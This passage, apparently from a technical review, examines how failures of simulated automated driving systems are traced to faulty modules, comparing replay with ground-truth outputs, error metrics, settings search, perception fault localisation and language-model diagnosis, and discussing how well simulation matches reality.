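Apollo's failures were more stable. Huai and colleagues used eight scenario generators to produce 6,158 scenarios, 658 of which ended in a collision, and reran each one nine times. Each round reproduced 86 to 91 per cent of the collisions, and 471 (72 per cent) recurred in all nine rounds. Of the other 187, 50 to 68 per cent recurred in each round. The simulator moves the car directly along the planned trajectory without simulating its tyres and brakes, so most of this variation probably came from message timing.

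### The arithmetic of safe reruns

Let q be the share of unmodified reruns in which the crash recurs. If a swap is useless, the probability that n reruns with the swap are all safe is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows how many safe reruns bring this below 5 per cent:

| q | Comparable failures in Huai and colleagues' study | Chance that one rerun is safe after a useless swap | Safe reruns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
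| 0.9 | Average of all 658 collisions | 10% | 2 |
| 0.6 | Average of the 187 that did not always recur | 40% | 4 |
| 0.2 | The crash at the traffic light | 80% | 14 |

The tester has to estimate q by rerunning the unmodified scenario. Even if all ten of ten reruns crash, q could still be below 1. At q = 0.74, ten crashes in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Using 0.74 as a cautious estimate, the tester needs three safe reruns with the swap.

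Wan and colleagues' published pseudocode performs each delta test only once. Suppose that planning is at fault and that no replacement makes any difference. If the first rerun crashes, the tool correctly attributes the failure to planning. If that rerun happens to be safe, the tool replaces perception next, and one more lucky run is enough to blame perception:

| q | Planning (correct) | Perception | Another module | No module |
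|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 16% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 0.1% |

When a crash seldom recurs, the tool will most likely attribute it to perception, because it tries perception first. The failures in Wan and colleagues' benchmark must have been much more repeatable, as the tool attributed all 18 planning faults correctly. At q = 0.85, it would have got all 18 right only about 5 per cent of the time.

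The binary search for a message is even more vulnerable, because one wrong result can send it to the wrong half of the messages. If each of ten results independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

A swap can also make a crash less likely without preventing it. Suppose 8 of 10 unmodified reruns crash, but only 3 of 10 reruns with true perception do. If the swap made no difference, a reduction at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions). Perception therefore probably contributed. Yet a tester who ran the swap only once would have had a 30 per cent chance of seeing a crash and concluding that perception was not at fault. Reporting both crash rates is better than calling the swap "safe" or "unsafe".

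Wan and colleagues' analysis of a perception fault took about 17 minutes, so repeating every test in it 4 times would take over an hour, and 14 times about four hours. A tester could save reruns by first identifying the failures that need them. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize, from a single run, tests whose results vary between runs. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 82 to 96 per cent.

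The tester can also try to raise q by simplifying the scenario. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, shortened failing tests for an elevator dispatcher and a mobile robot. They ran each shortened test repeatedly and used statistical comparisons to check that it still produced the same failure. The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals, because the discarded parts had introduced random variation. If removing irrelevant traffic from a driving scenario raised q from 0.2 to 0.9, the tester would need 2 safe reruns instead of 14.

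### Making reruns more alike

In synchronous simulation, the simulator advances by a small step, such as 0.05 seconds, and waits for the driving system to respond, so the car doesn't travel further when the processor is busy. Calculations within a step can still vary. Osikowicz and colleagues describe their scenarios as running in such a loop, yet repeated runs diverged on all 220 CARLA routes, and on 217 of them within the first three observations. Outcomes in CARLA can still be stable, since Zhong and colleagues' 200 unmodified reruns with Openpilot all ended as before.

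Making the simulator wait for the driving software also hides the software's delays. A perception module that takes 0.3 seconds appears to respond immediately unless the tester adds the delay back. A crash caused by slow software may therefore disappear before the tester has replaced any module's output with ground truth.

Even if the crash recurs, the 300th message of a rerun may not correspond to the 300th message of the failed run. Wan and colleagues instead match messages by the car's movement. They divide its position, velocity and acceleration by fixed units and treat messages with the same rounded results as equivalent. In their example, the car sends a planning message at the coordinates (3, 1) metres in one run and at (3.1, 1.05) in another. With a unit of 0.2 metres, both positions round down to (15, 5), so the messages are equivalent if their rounded velocities and accelerations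 also match.

Rounding puts coordinates of 3.19 and 3.21 metres into different groups although they are only 2 centimetres apart. Larger rounding units make such splits rarer but put more messages into each group. For the control fault that the tool missed, some groups from the failed run never occurred in the rerun, so the tool chose the most similar message instead. Control faults may be especially hard to match because a wrong braking command directly changes the velocity and acceleration that define the groups.

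**Testing the planner on fixed inputs.** Huai and colleagues' tool, DeFT, relies on the fact that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware always produce the same output from the same inputs and internal state. It reconstructs those inputs from a recording:

1. For each planned trajectory, list the messages that planning could have received before publishing it.
2. Estimate when planning began that cycle. This must be after the prediction message that triggered it and before the trajectory appeared.
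3. Choose one message of each type from before that time, favouring newer ones. Never choose one older than planning used in the previous cycle.
4. Run the planner on these inputs in their original order, which also restores its memory.
5. Keep each set of inputs that reproduces the recorded trajectory closely enough.

DeFT reproduced 97 per cent of about 231,000 trajectories exactly, compared with about 0.5 per cent in an ordinary rerun. It reproduced the faulty trajectory every time for all 658 collisions, and took 44 to 78 per cent less time to reproduce a failure than rerunning the scenario until it crashed again.

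These tests are open-loop, so they show that the planner would choose the same dangerous trajectory again, but not whether a different one would have prevented the crash. DeFT also counts planning as faulty whenever the planned trajectory leads to the collision, even if planning received a wrong prediction. A tester could correct that prediction in the reconstructed inputs and run the planner again. One run would be enough to show whether the correction changes the plan, but testing whether the new plan avoids the crash would still take repeated closed-loop runs.

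With paired seeds, the tester runs the scenario with and without the swap on the same seed, then repeats this with other seeds. Suppose the seed decides whether another car changes lanes early, and the original system crashes with 6 of 10 seeds. If everything else is repeatable, the system will still crash with the same 6 seeds after a swap that makes no difference. Even one seed that changes from crash to safe therefore shows that the swap had an effect, whereas unpaired runs would need a clear gap between the two crash rates.

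Pairing seeds stops helping once the trajectories diverge, whether by chance or because of the swap. If the ego vehicle arrives later and one more car chooses a direction at a junction, that car uses the next random number, and every later choice uses the number after the one it would have used. Giving each road user its own random sequence limits this problem, but no seed controls message timing or the order of parallel calculations. Paired seeds are therefore likely to work better in MetaDrive, where only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, than in CARLA.

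### Failures that almost any change would prevent

Falsifiers tend to return fragile failures. Suppose that out of 1,000 scenarios, 10 always crash, 200 have a 10% chance of crashing in each run, and the rest never crash. A falsifier that runs each scenario once will find about 10 + 20 = 30 failures, and two-thirds of them will have a q of 0.1. If it runs each scenario ten times and keeps the worst result, it will find about 140, nearly all of them fragile. Amini and colleagues found the same tendency with Pylot, where keeping the worst of ten runs raised distance violations from 19 to 66.

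The problem remains even with a perfectly repeatable simulator. A falsifier often stops at the first violation it finds, which may be very slight, as in the earlier speeding example. Such a failure can recur in every unmodified rerun and still disappear after almost any change.

Suppose a car clips the rear wheel of a bicycle crossing its path at 5 metres per second, when the cyclist needed only another 0.02 seconds to get clear. Perception had placed a parked van 20 centimetres too far from the lane. Given the true object list, the planner brakes at 1 metre per second squared for 1.2 seconds as the car passes the van. The car then reaches the cyclist's path about 0.05 seconds later than in the original run and misses the bicycle by roughly 15 centimetres. The error about the van was a but-for cause of the collision, but correcting it would do little to make the car safer around cyclists.

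A control rerun can expose this. Besides correcting the object list, the tester makes an irrelevant change of similar size in separate reruns, for example by moving a correctly located parked car 20 centimetres towards the lane. The table compares possible results for the cyclist with those for a stopped lorry that perception doesn't detect until it is 20 metres away:

| Rerun | Cyclist: crashes in 20 runs | Lorry: crashes in 20 runs |
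|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 20 |
| Another parked car moved by 20 cm | 3 | 20 |
| True object list | 2 | 0 |

Without the middle row, a tester would attribute both crashes to perception. The row supports that verdict only for the lorry, because a new error prevents the cyclist's crash almost as well as the correction does. The tester should look for a more severe version of the cyclist scenario. If the cyclist starts 0.2 seconds later, for instance, a delay of 0.05 seconds no longer prevents the crash, so a replay will be more informative.

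The control should go through the same interface as the swap and put a similar load on the processor, so that timing doesn't explain the difference in their results. It should change the object list as much as the swap does, not change the car's movement as much. If it had to match the movement, the control for the lorry would have to make the car stop, which would also prevent the crash. Matching is hardest when the swap restores a missing object, because no shift in position is obviously equivalent. Adding an object of the same class somewhere harmless may be the closest option.

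No published tool for attributing driving failures appears to include such a control. Valle and colleagues come close, with repeated runs and statistical comparisons, but they shorten the test instead of replacing modules, and they did not test a driving system. Zheng and colleagues ran each case in their benchmark at least three times, but a crash with q = 0.6 would recur in three straight runs 22 per cent of the time. Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to perception errors, which resembles a control, but they wanted to find out how rare such crashes might be, not which module caused them.

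## How well does replay agree with other ways of finding the faulty module?

A quicker method than repeated reruns would be to compare each module's recorded output with ground truth and blame the module that was wrong. MoDitector, which searches for failures of a chosen module, works this way, and Wang and colleagues checked its attributions by replay. Other tools change the surroundings, the driving system's settings or the components inside perception, and the newest use language models to analyse a single recording.

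### One error measure for each module

MoDitector measures the errors of four modules throughout a simulated run with Pylot in CARLA:

| Module | What MoDitector measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How poorly the detected boxes overlap the true ones | 0.5 |
| Prediction | The largest distance between a predicted position and the true one | 0.1 |
| Planning | How often the planned trajectory touches the predicted path of a detected object | 0 |
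| Control | The gap between planned and actual position one step later, plus the gap in speed | 0.05 |

It attributes a crash to a module only if that module, and no other, exceeded its limit in the last half second before impact.

Wang and colleagues designed these measures to judge each module relative to the input it received. For example, if perception places a car half a metre too far to the left, MoDitector shifts the car's true future path left by half a metre before comparing it with the prediction. Planning only has to avoid objects at the positions given in the object list, even if those positions are wrong.

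However, this shift corrects for a wrong position but not a wrong speed. Suppose a nearby car drives at 10 metres per second and the tracker estimates 9. A prediction that correctly extends this estimate is 0.5 metres short after half a second. That is about five times the limit, so MoDitector would attribute the tracker's error to prediction.

The perception measure has a different weakness. Its formula is

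error = 1 − average of [(D − d) / D × overlap]

The average covers the detected objects, D is the range of perception, and d is the object's distance from the car. The overlap is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for one that misses the object entirely. With a range of 50 metres, the formula gives these results:

| Scene | Error | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 10 m, perfect box | 0.2 | No |
| Car at 10 m, overlap of one half | 0.6 | Yes |
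| Car at 30 m, perfect box | 0.6 | Yes |
| Car at 10 m, perfect box; pedestrian at 8 m, not detected | 0.2 | No |

The perfect box at 30 metres counts as an error only because the car is far away. The missed pedestrian doesn't affect the average because perception never detected her. Prediction and planning would also pass, since neither received any information about her, so MoDitector wouldn't attribute a collision with her to any module. If the tool follows the published formula, its perception failures will include few completely missed objects. In the published example, the ego vehicle turns left, places other cars further to the left than they are, and accelerates into a collision.

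### Replaying MoDitector's verdicts

To check a verdict, Wang and colleagues reran the crash and replaced the accused module's output with ground truth, starting from its first error in the last half second. The numbers below are averages over three repeats:

| Attributed to | Crashes | Averted by the replacement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 49.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 67.3 | 89.3% |

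For planning and control, they used the immediate-braking test described earlier.

About 14 crashes per repeat persisted, 6 attributed to perception and 8 to prediction. Wang and colleagues explain that both modules come early in the chain, so the later modules may still make an unsafe decision even when given correct information. If so, these crashes resemble case B, in which the planner would have crashed even with perfect perception, and elimination would attribute them to planning. But the correction began at most half a second before impact, so there may have been too little time to avoid the crash. The tracker or the planner may also have retained an earlier error.

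The braking test could help separate these explanations. If braking from the same moment would have prevented one of the 14 crashes, the planner had enough time but failed to use the correct information. If braking would not have prevented the crash either, the correction probably came too late, and the tester should start it a second or two earlier.

Wang and colleagues ran CARLA in synchronous mode to reduce variation between runs, but they report no unmodified reruns, so we can't tell how many of the crashes that disappeared would have disappeared anyway. In the experiments by Amini and colleagues described earlier, nearly all the distance violations with Pylot in CARLA disappeared in at least some repeats.

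They also replaced only the module blamed for the crash. Since ground-truth predictions can hide perception errors, replay might have supported blaming either module for some of these crashes. A stricter test would also replace the other modules, leaving the blamed one in place, and check that the crash still happens.

They also didn't replay the crashes that MoDitector left unattributed, so the 89 per cent is the share of verdicts that replay confirmed and doesn't measure how many perception failures the tool missed. The error measures could still be a good way to decide which module to replay first, because they take very little time to compute. Calculating the feedback for a scenario took 0.11 seconds on average, compared with 173 seconds for the simulation itself.

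### Changing the surroundings until the accident disappears

ROCAS, the 2024 tool by Feng and colleagues, needs no ground-truth output for any module. It compares the accident with a similar run that ended safely:

1. Recreate the accident in a simulator.
2. Search for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, such as a different speed for another car.
3. Compare the messages in the two runs to find the module that deviated first.
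4. Restore the original surroundings and search that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The car must drive as before until shortly before the accident.

For step 3, ROCAS gives each pair of messages a difference score between 0 and 1. Single values score 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ at all. Lists score 1 if their lengths differ, and otherwise get the average score of their parts. If one of four values differs, the messages score 0.25. Because even tiny differences count in full, ordinary variation between runs produces a constant background of differences. ROCAS looks for a sudden rise above this background and follows the connections between modules back from control to the earliest module involved.

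In one type of accident, Apollo collides with a car driving at 0.98 metres per second, which its prediction module treats as stationary because the speed is below 0.99. ROCAS finds that the collision doesn't happen if the car drives at 1.2 metres per second, and that prediction is the first module to deviate. It then prevents the original collision by lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.50. Replacing prediction with ground truth should identify the same module, but it would not identify the threshold.

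Step 3 makes it feasible to search for the responsible setting. Apollo has 1,114 settings, but none of its four main modules has more than 222. When Feng and colleagues searched all 1,114 without first choosing a module, they found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

ROCAS found the responsible setting for 10 of 12 accident types in a test on 144 accidents involving Apollo and a research system called LAV. Earlier papers had confirmed these accidents, and a result counted as correct if ROCAS identified the same setting they had. The ROCAS paper reports one result per type, and three of the types contain 116 of the 144 accidents, so we can't calculate a success rate per accident.

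In the two accident types where ROCAS found no setting, it identified perception as the first module to deviate, but Feng and colleagues attribute these accidents to missing functions. In one type, another vehicle hits the stationary ego vehicle from the side or from behind, which most driving systems have no function to prevent. A true object list would presumably not have prevented the collision, so replay would not attribute it to perception, whereas comparing messages points to perception. The comparison may have been misleading because ROCAS moved the other car, which changes the object list even if perception is correct in both runs.

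A settings change that prevents an accident can still be a poor repair. LAV brakes when a learned model estimates a probability above 0.1 that it should, and in one type of accident it stopped for a traffic light that didn't apply to it. ROCAS prevented this by raising the limit to 0.9, but LAV might then drive through a red light that does apply when the model's estimate is only 0.8. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 scenarios, and the car completed its route more often. However, these scenarios were small variations of the original accidents, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic lights.

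### Faults inside perception

When ground-truth replay attributes a crash to perception, developers still have to find which perception component is faulty. Another group, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), developed IRCA for this in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*. IRCA starts from a wrong entry in the final object list instead of a crash, and replaces the outputs of individual components with true objects.

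In Autoware, several branches of components process the sensor data, and their results are merged later. To find the relevant branch, IRCA first corrects the shortest one and checks whether the merged result becomes right. It then corrects the first half of the components in the relevant branch. If the final result is still wrong, the second half must contain a fault. IRCA also checks the first half's own output, and it repeats the division until it has classified every component.

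The separate check of the first half matters because replacing a component's output isn't the same as repairing the component. In a real failure, Autoware did not recognize a traffic cone. In one branch, a lidar detector sometimes missed the cone, and a validation step wrongly removed it when the detector did find it. If both faults apply, the results for this branch are:

| Change | Does the branch report the cone? |
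|---|---|
| Replace the detector's output with true objects | No, validation removes the cone |
| Replace validation's output with true objects | Yes |
| Repair validation only | No, the detector still misses the cone |
| Repair both | Yes |

A tester who stops after the first successful replacement will blame validation, and the repaired software will still miss the cone.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared IRCA with the replay search by Wan and colleagues, which they applied to the components of perception. The table gives the share of faulty components that each method found, and the average time per case:

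| Faults in Autoware | Replay search | IRCA |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted fault | 91% in 1.6 min | 98% in 1.6 min |
| Two inserted faults | 43% in 2.7 min | 90% in 3.9 min |
| Real faults | 56% in 3.6 min | 95% in 4.7 min |

The 43 per cent understates how well the replay search works, because the search stops once it has found one component and so can find at most half of the faults when there are two. The component it named was faulty 86 per cent of the time. Most of the real failures in the study involved more than one component, which is good evidence that failures with several faults occur in practice and means that the search often stops too early.

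IRCA's scores depend on what counts as a correct answer. A failure may have several sufficient repairs, because correcting any one branch can be enough for the merged list to contain the object. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared IRCA's answer with the closest of these repairs, its F1 score was 97 per cent for the pipeline that combines camera and lidar. The score fell to 78 per cent when they required all the faulty components in all branches. They also excluded faults within a branch that cause a failure only in combination, because they had not found any in Autoware.

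In another case, Autoware stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if it were an obstacle. IRCA ruled out object recognition, and further analysis showed that planning received unfiltered lidar points as well as the finished object list. The false obstacle reached planning through those points. Replacing only the object list would not prevent a stop like this, and a tester might wrongly conclude that planning had mishandled correct information. Before a replay, testers should check that they have replaced everything planning receives from the sensors.

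### Diagnosis from a single recording

Some methods need no reruns, such as ACAV, the 2024 tool that analyses accident recordings. Shaw and colleagues explain that it first discards irrelevant parts of the recording, based on the map, detected vehicles, predictions and planning decisions. It then uses safety specifications to identify the events that contributed to the accident and lists them in order. A developer can follow how the accident unfolded, but cannot test whether it would have happened without a particular event, because nothing is rerun.

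HINT, the July 2026 tool by Zheng and colleagues, converts a recording into a timeline of module outputs, an overhead map of the traffic and a written description of the failure. For each suspected module, its language models then check whether the module's inputs explain its output, and whether that output fits what later modules did and makes sense on the map. HINT must determine whether an error started the failure, came from an earlier module, was a reaction to another problem or was irrelevant.

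In one real bug, Apollo waited behind an almost stationary vehicle although there was room to overtake. Planning was cautious because prediction had produced a path that might block the manoeuvre. The faulty code discarded the correct path when the other vehicle was close. The recorded prediction didn't match what the other vehicle did, but someone who looked only at the car's behaviour might have blamed planning.

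HINT identified the correct module for eight of nine real bugs (88.9 per cent), which is encouraging, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 to almost 100 per cent. Five of the nine bugs were in planning, so always answering "planning" would have scored 56 per cent. When Zheng and colleagues removed the map and the written description, the tool got only a third of the bugs right, and half of its attempts ran out of time.

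HINT's 72 test cases contain only faults in control, planning and prediction, because testing perception would require reproducible failures with reliable labels. The results are therefore no evidence that HINT can distinguish a perception failure from a planning failure. Each failure also occurred within 5 seconds of the faulty behaviour, so the tests don't cover errors that remain in memory for longer. Zheng and colleagues, like Wan and colleagues, assume that one module is mainly at fault.

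*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of driverless mining trucks at Volvo Autonomous Solutions. Investigations there often start with a worker's short report and several gigabytes of recorded data. The paper's system, from November 2026, first extracts a timeline of relevant events. Several language-model agents then analyse the timeline separately with different methods, such as working backwards from the failure through a tree of possible causes. The system ranks an explanation higher if several agents reach it independently. If the worker suggested a cause, only one agent sees the suggestion, so that it doesn't influence the others.

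The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents and gave it the code from before each repair. They counted how often one of its first three explanations named a place that the repair had changed, and compared it with a single agent that had the same model and tools:

| Correct location | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| File | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
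| Function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

With 12 incidents, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. Using several agents also cost about nine times as much, although a typical analysis cost less than 9 dollars.

Two engineers who knew the repairs then judged the system's explanations. One accepted at least one of the first three explanations in 9 incidents, and the other did so in 4. In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another incident, both accepted an explanation that pointed to none of the changed code. So a correct location doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, and experts who know the repair may disagree about whether an explanation is right.

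A plausible cause can lead an investigator to the wrong code. In one case, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a forbidden drop. A worker noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The fault was in software that searched for impassable terrain only below a certain speed, so going slightly too fast switched the search off. Preventing the excess speed would presumably have kept the truck off the edge, so the worker had probably found a but-for cause, but the code that needed repair was the terrain search. The single agent followed the worker's theory in all three of its explanations. The multi-agent system found the fault but ranked the correct explanation third because only one agent had reached it.

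A diagnosis from the recording could help a tester choose which reruns to do, and might reduce the 32 possible combinations of real and replaced modules to a few. Seegers and colleagues suggest a related step for future work, testing each proposed cause in a simulator.

### Comparing the results

The methods differ in what they need and in the faults that researchers have tested them on:

| Method | Reruns with a change? | Data needed | Faults tested | Main result |
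|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by Wan and colleagues | Yes | Simulator and module messages | 8 real and 39 inserted faults in Apollo | Right module every time |
| MoDitector | Only to check verdicts | One simulated run with ground truth | Crashes in Pylot with unknown causes | Replay confirmed 89% of perception and prediction verdicts |
| ROCAS | Yes | Simulator and adjustable settings | Unsuitable settings in Apollo and LAV | Right setting for 10 of 12 accident types |
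| ACAV | No | One recording | Inserted faults in Apollo | Right events in 96% (prediction) and 86% (planning) of accidents |
| IRCA | Yes, inside perception | Repeatable sensor data and true objects | Real and inserted perception faults in Autoware | Found 95% of faulty components in real failures |
| HINT | No | One recording and the scenario | Control, planning and prediction faults in Apollo | Right module in 8 of 9 real bugs |
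| Heavy-vehicle system | No | Failure report, recording and code | Real faults in mining trucks | Right module in 11 of 12 incidents, within three attempts |

We can't rank the methods by these percentages, because they measure different things. MoDitector can leave a crash unattributed, and its 89 per cent covers only the crashes it attributed. HINT's 88.9 per cent covers every real bug in its benchmark, so its closeness to MoDitector's figure is a coincidence.

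The researchers also define the right answer differently. For HINT, it is the module where they inserted a fault, and for the mining trucks, it is the code that developers later changed. MoDitector's crashes have no known cause, so its score measures only agreement with replay. Two methods could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if both attributed a crash to prediction when the cause was a wrong speed from the tracker.

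The difficulty of the task varies too. HINT's benchmark has faults in three modules, whereas ROCAS has to find one setting among hundreds. The heavy-vehicle system gets three explanations per incident. It located the right module in 11 of 12 incidents, but in only 9 when just its first explanation counted.

Direct comparisons would be more informative, but there are few. Besides the comparison of IRCA with the replay search, Zheng and colleagues tested HINT against ACAV and a check modelled on MoDitector's error measures. They report that HINT was substantially more accurate than either. They explain that an error measure may flag a module whose output is wrong only because of an earlier module, and that ACAV doesn't handle broken traffic rules or unfinished routes well. They did not test replay, so their results don't show how it compares with HINT.

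Comparisons are lacking partly because the field is new. Shaw and colleagues' mapping study of January 2026 covers work up to February 2025. They screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 search results by hand and kept 15 papers. Two of these catalogue past bugs and repairs without proposing a debugging method. Only the papers on ACAV, ROCAS and the replay tool by Wan and colleagues trace a failure to messages between modules. Newer tools have appeared since then. Zheng and colleagues mention ADSDx, from December 2025, which also reruns accidents with ground-truth replacements.

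A fair comparison would run every applicable method on the same failures, including perception faults and cases with two faults. Researchers would have to verify each answer by repairing the faults separately and together. They would also have to count missing answers as well as wrong ones, and they should rerun every failure unchanged.

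## Does a verdict reached in simulation hold for a real car?

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian in a dark coat because the detector misses her against a dark wall. When the scenario is replayed with the true object list given to the planner, the car doesn't hit her, and repeated reruns give the same result. The tester can conclude that the simulated crash depended on the missed detection. But more reruns in the same simulator can't show whether the detector would also miss her in images from a real camera in the same place. It may have failed only because the simulator draws dark cloth as a flat patch.

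A verdict against planning depends less on how realistic the simulated images are. If the car still crashes when given a true object list, the look of the images didn't cause the crash, although unrealistic brakes or road users might have. Test engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly consider some simulators adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

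Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, write that a simulator can mislead by producing failures that don't happen in reality (false alarms) or by missing failures that do (false confidence). Of the 235 studies they examined on the differences between simulation and reality, only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as detector accuracy together with the car's behaviour. Even combining measures doesn't establish which differences change a test's result.

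### Perception errors that a simulator creates or hides

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compares simulated copies of two road junctions with recordings from real roadside lidar sensors. The simulated road users were smaller than the real ones and returned fewer laser points. In one copy, the sensor's position was also slightly off. The study trained its detector on simulated data, but a detector trained on real data would face the same differences when run in simulation. It might miss a simulated car that it would have found on the road, because the simulated car returns too few points.

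The copies also contained no walking pedestrians, so testing in them could not show that a detector is bad at finding pedestrians. Neural rendering, which learns a model of a scene from recorded images and draws it from new viewpoints, also leaves things out. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) excluded scenes at night and in heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving data could reproduce lens flare or water spray at the time. The renderer it used also treats every road user as a rigid object, which suits a car better than a person walking.

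Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both kinds of mistake with a small model car on an indoor track. They ran the same courses in simulation, with the real car, and in two mixed set-ups. In one, the real car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, it drove on real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

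| Driving system | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles | Real car, real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 8 |
| End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

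The second row shows a ground-truth replay with a physical car. Motion-capture cameras around the track measured where the obstacles were, and the planner received these positions instead of perception's output. All eight runs then succeeded, so the researchers attribute the physical car's failures to perception. A tester working only in simulation could not have reached this verdict, because the modular system had no failures there to replay.

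The end-to-end system shows the opposite problem. Trained on real camera images, it left the lane in all five simulated runs but in none of the real ones. Replacing the simulated images with real ones would prevent these failures, and a tester might correctly conclude that the simulated images had caused them. But developers would then be fixing a fault that the real car doesn't have on this course.

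The attribution to perception is plausible but not certain. If the true positions had made no difference, all four failures would still fall by chance in the runs without them about 4 per cent of the time. The motion-capture cameras, like the all-seeing oracle described earlier, could track obstacles that the car's lidar could not yet detect, and the researchers say the modular system failed because obstacles came into view late. But the same perception software passed every simulated run with the obstacles in the same places, so the late view is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The real car's motion may also have contributed, since the car failed twice even with simulated sensor data.

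The researchers acknowledge that the small car, simple tracks and basic graphics may have exaggerated the differences. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and better simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree.

### Running the same detector on matched scenes

A tester can check whether a detector makes the same errors on real and simulated data by running it on two versions of the same scene. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this with real recordings and a simulated copy in which the camera repeats the real camera's path frame by frame. It runs the same perception models on both, so any difference in their output comes from the images.

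Two other studies compared a standard detection score on real images with the score on matched artificial ones. Lindström and colleagues used neural rendering. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives in a detailed simulator model of two South Korean districts, then used an image generator to make the results more realistic. The table gives the share of its real-image score that each detector kept:

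| Detector | Neural rendering | Simulator images | Simulator images made more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 42% | 48% | 61% |
| PETR | 52% | 51% | 59% |
| DETR3D | Not tested | 58% | 69% |
| BEVFormer | 76% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first column can't be compared directly with the others, because the two studies used different recordings. Every detector in that column received the same images, yet the share ranged from 42 to 76 per cent, so a simulator that is adequate for one detector may be poor for another. The figures for the simulator images also include errors in the reconstruction. The corners of the simulated vehicles' boxes were 0.57 metres from the real ones on average, so a detector would have lost some points even if the images had looked perfect.

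Some of the gap may come from the sensors rather than the simulation. *DriveE2E* notes that detectors often do worse on real data from a different car with different sensors, even at the same junction. The simulated sensors in the matched scenes should therefore resemble those of the car under test.

For attribution, a tester needs to know whether the detector makes the same mistakes on real and simulated images, which similar scores don't guarantee. A detector could miss 10 of 100 pedestrians in both sets but miss different ones. Lindström and colleagues therefore also measured "detection agreement" by treating the detections on one set as the correct answers for the other, and then the reverse. Agreement was 77 per cent for BEVFormer and 46 per cent for FCOS3D.

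A count of individual errors is easier to apply to a crash. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 200 matched pedestrian crossings and counts how often it misses the pedestrian for at least a second:

| | Missed in the rendered version | Detected in the rendered version |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed in the real recording** | 6 | 4 |
| **Detected in the real recording** | 24 | 166 |

Of the 30 misses in rendered scenes, 6 (20 per cent) also happened in the real recordings. A simulated crash that depends on such a miss is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of a real weakness. However, 4 of the 10 real misses did not happen in the rendered scenes. The 20 per cent figure may be too high for a crash found by a falsifier, because the search also favours scenes that confuse the detector only because of how the simulator draws them. The matched crossings should resemble the failed scenario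 in distance, lighting and how much of the pedestrian is visible.

Developers can also make the detector less sensitive to rendering errors by training it further on artificial images. In the study by Lindström and colleagues, this raised FCOS3D's score on rendered images from 13.5 to 24.5 without reducing its score on real ones. PETR improved on rendered images too, but its score on real ones fell from 38.6 to 31.4. If the real car doesn't use the retrained detector, the simulation tests a different system.

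### Simulated failures on a test track

The most direct check is to repeat the scenario physically. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a full-size car running Apollo 3.5 on a test track in California. They chose seven versions of their scenario with the hesitating pedestrian, two that had been unsafe in simulation and five that had been safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

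Of 8 track runs of the versions that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were also unsafe (62.5 per cent), including one collision. Of 15 track runs of the versions that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe (93.3 per cent). If simulation and track results were unrelated, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. But 23 runs are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 62.5 per cent figure is about 24 to 91 per cent.

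The outcomes also varied considerably between runs of the same version. For one version, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation probably came from the equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

These rates describe whether an unsafe simulated run led to an unsafe real one, not whether both had the same cause. Fremont and colleagues looked for causes by replaying the track recordings in Apollo's visualisation tool, which displays the output of perception, prediction and planning. They call the results hypothesized causes:

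| Version | Track runs | Unsafe runs | Suspected module in each unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unsafe version | 4 | 2 | Perception, planning |
| Second unsafe version | 4 | 3 | Prediction, planning, planning |
| One of the safe versions | 3 | 1 | Planning |
| The other four safe versions | 12 | 0 | None |

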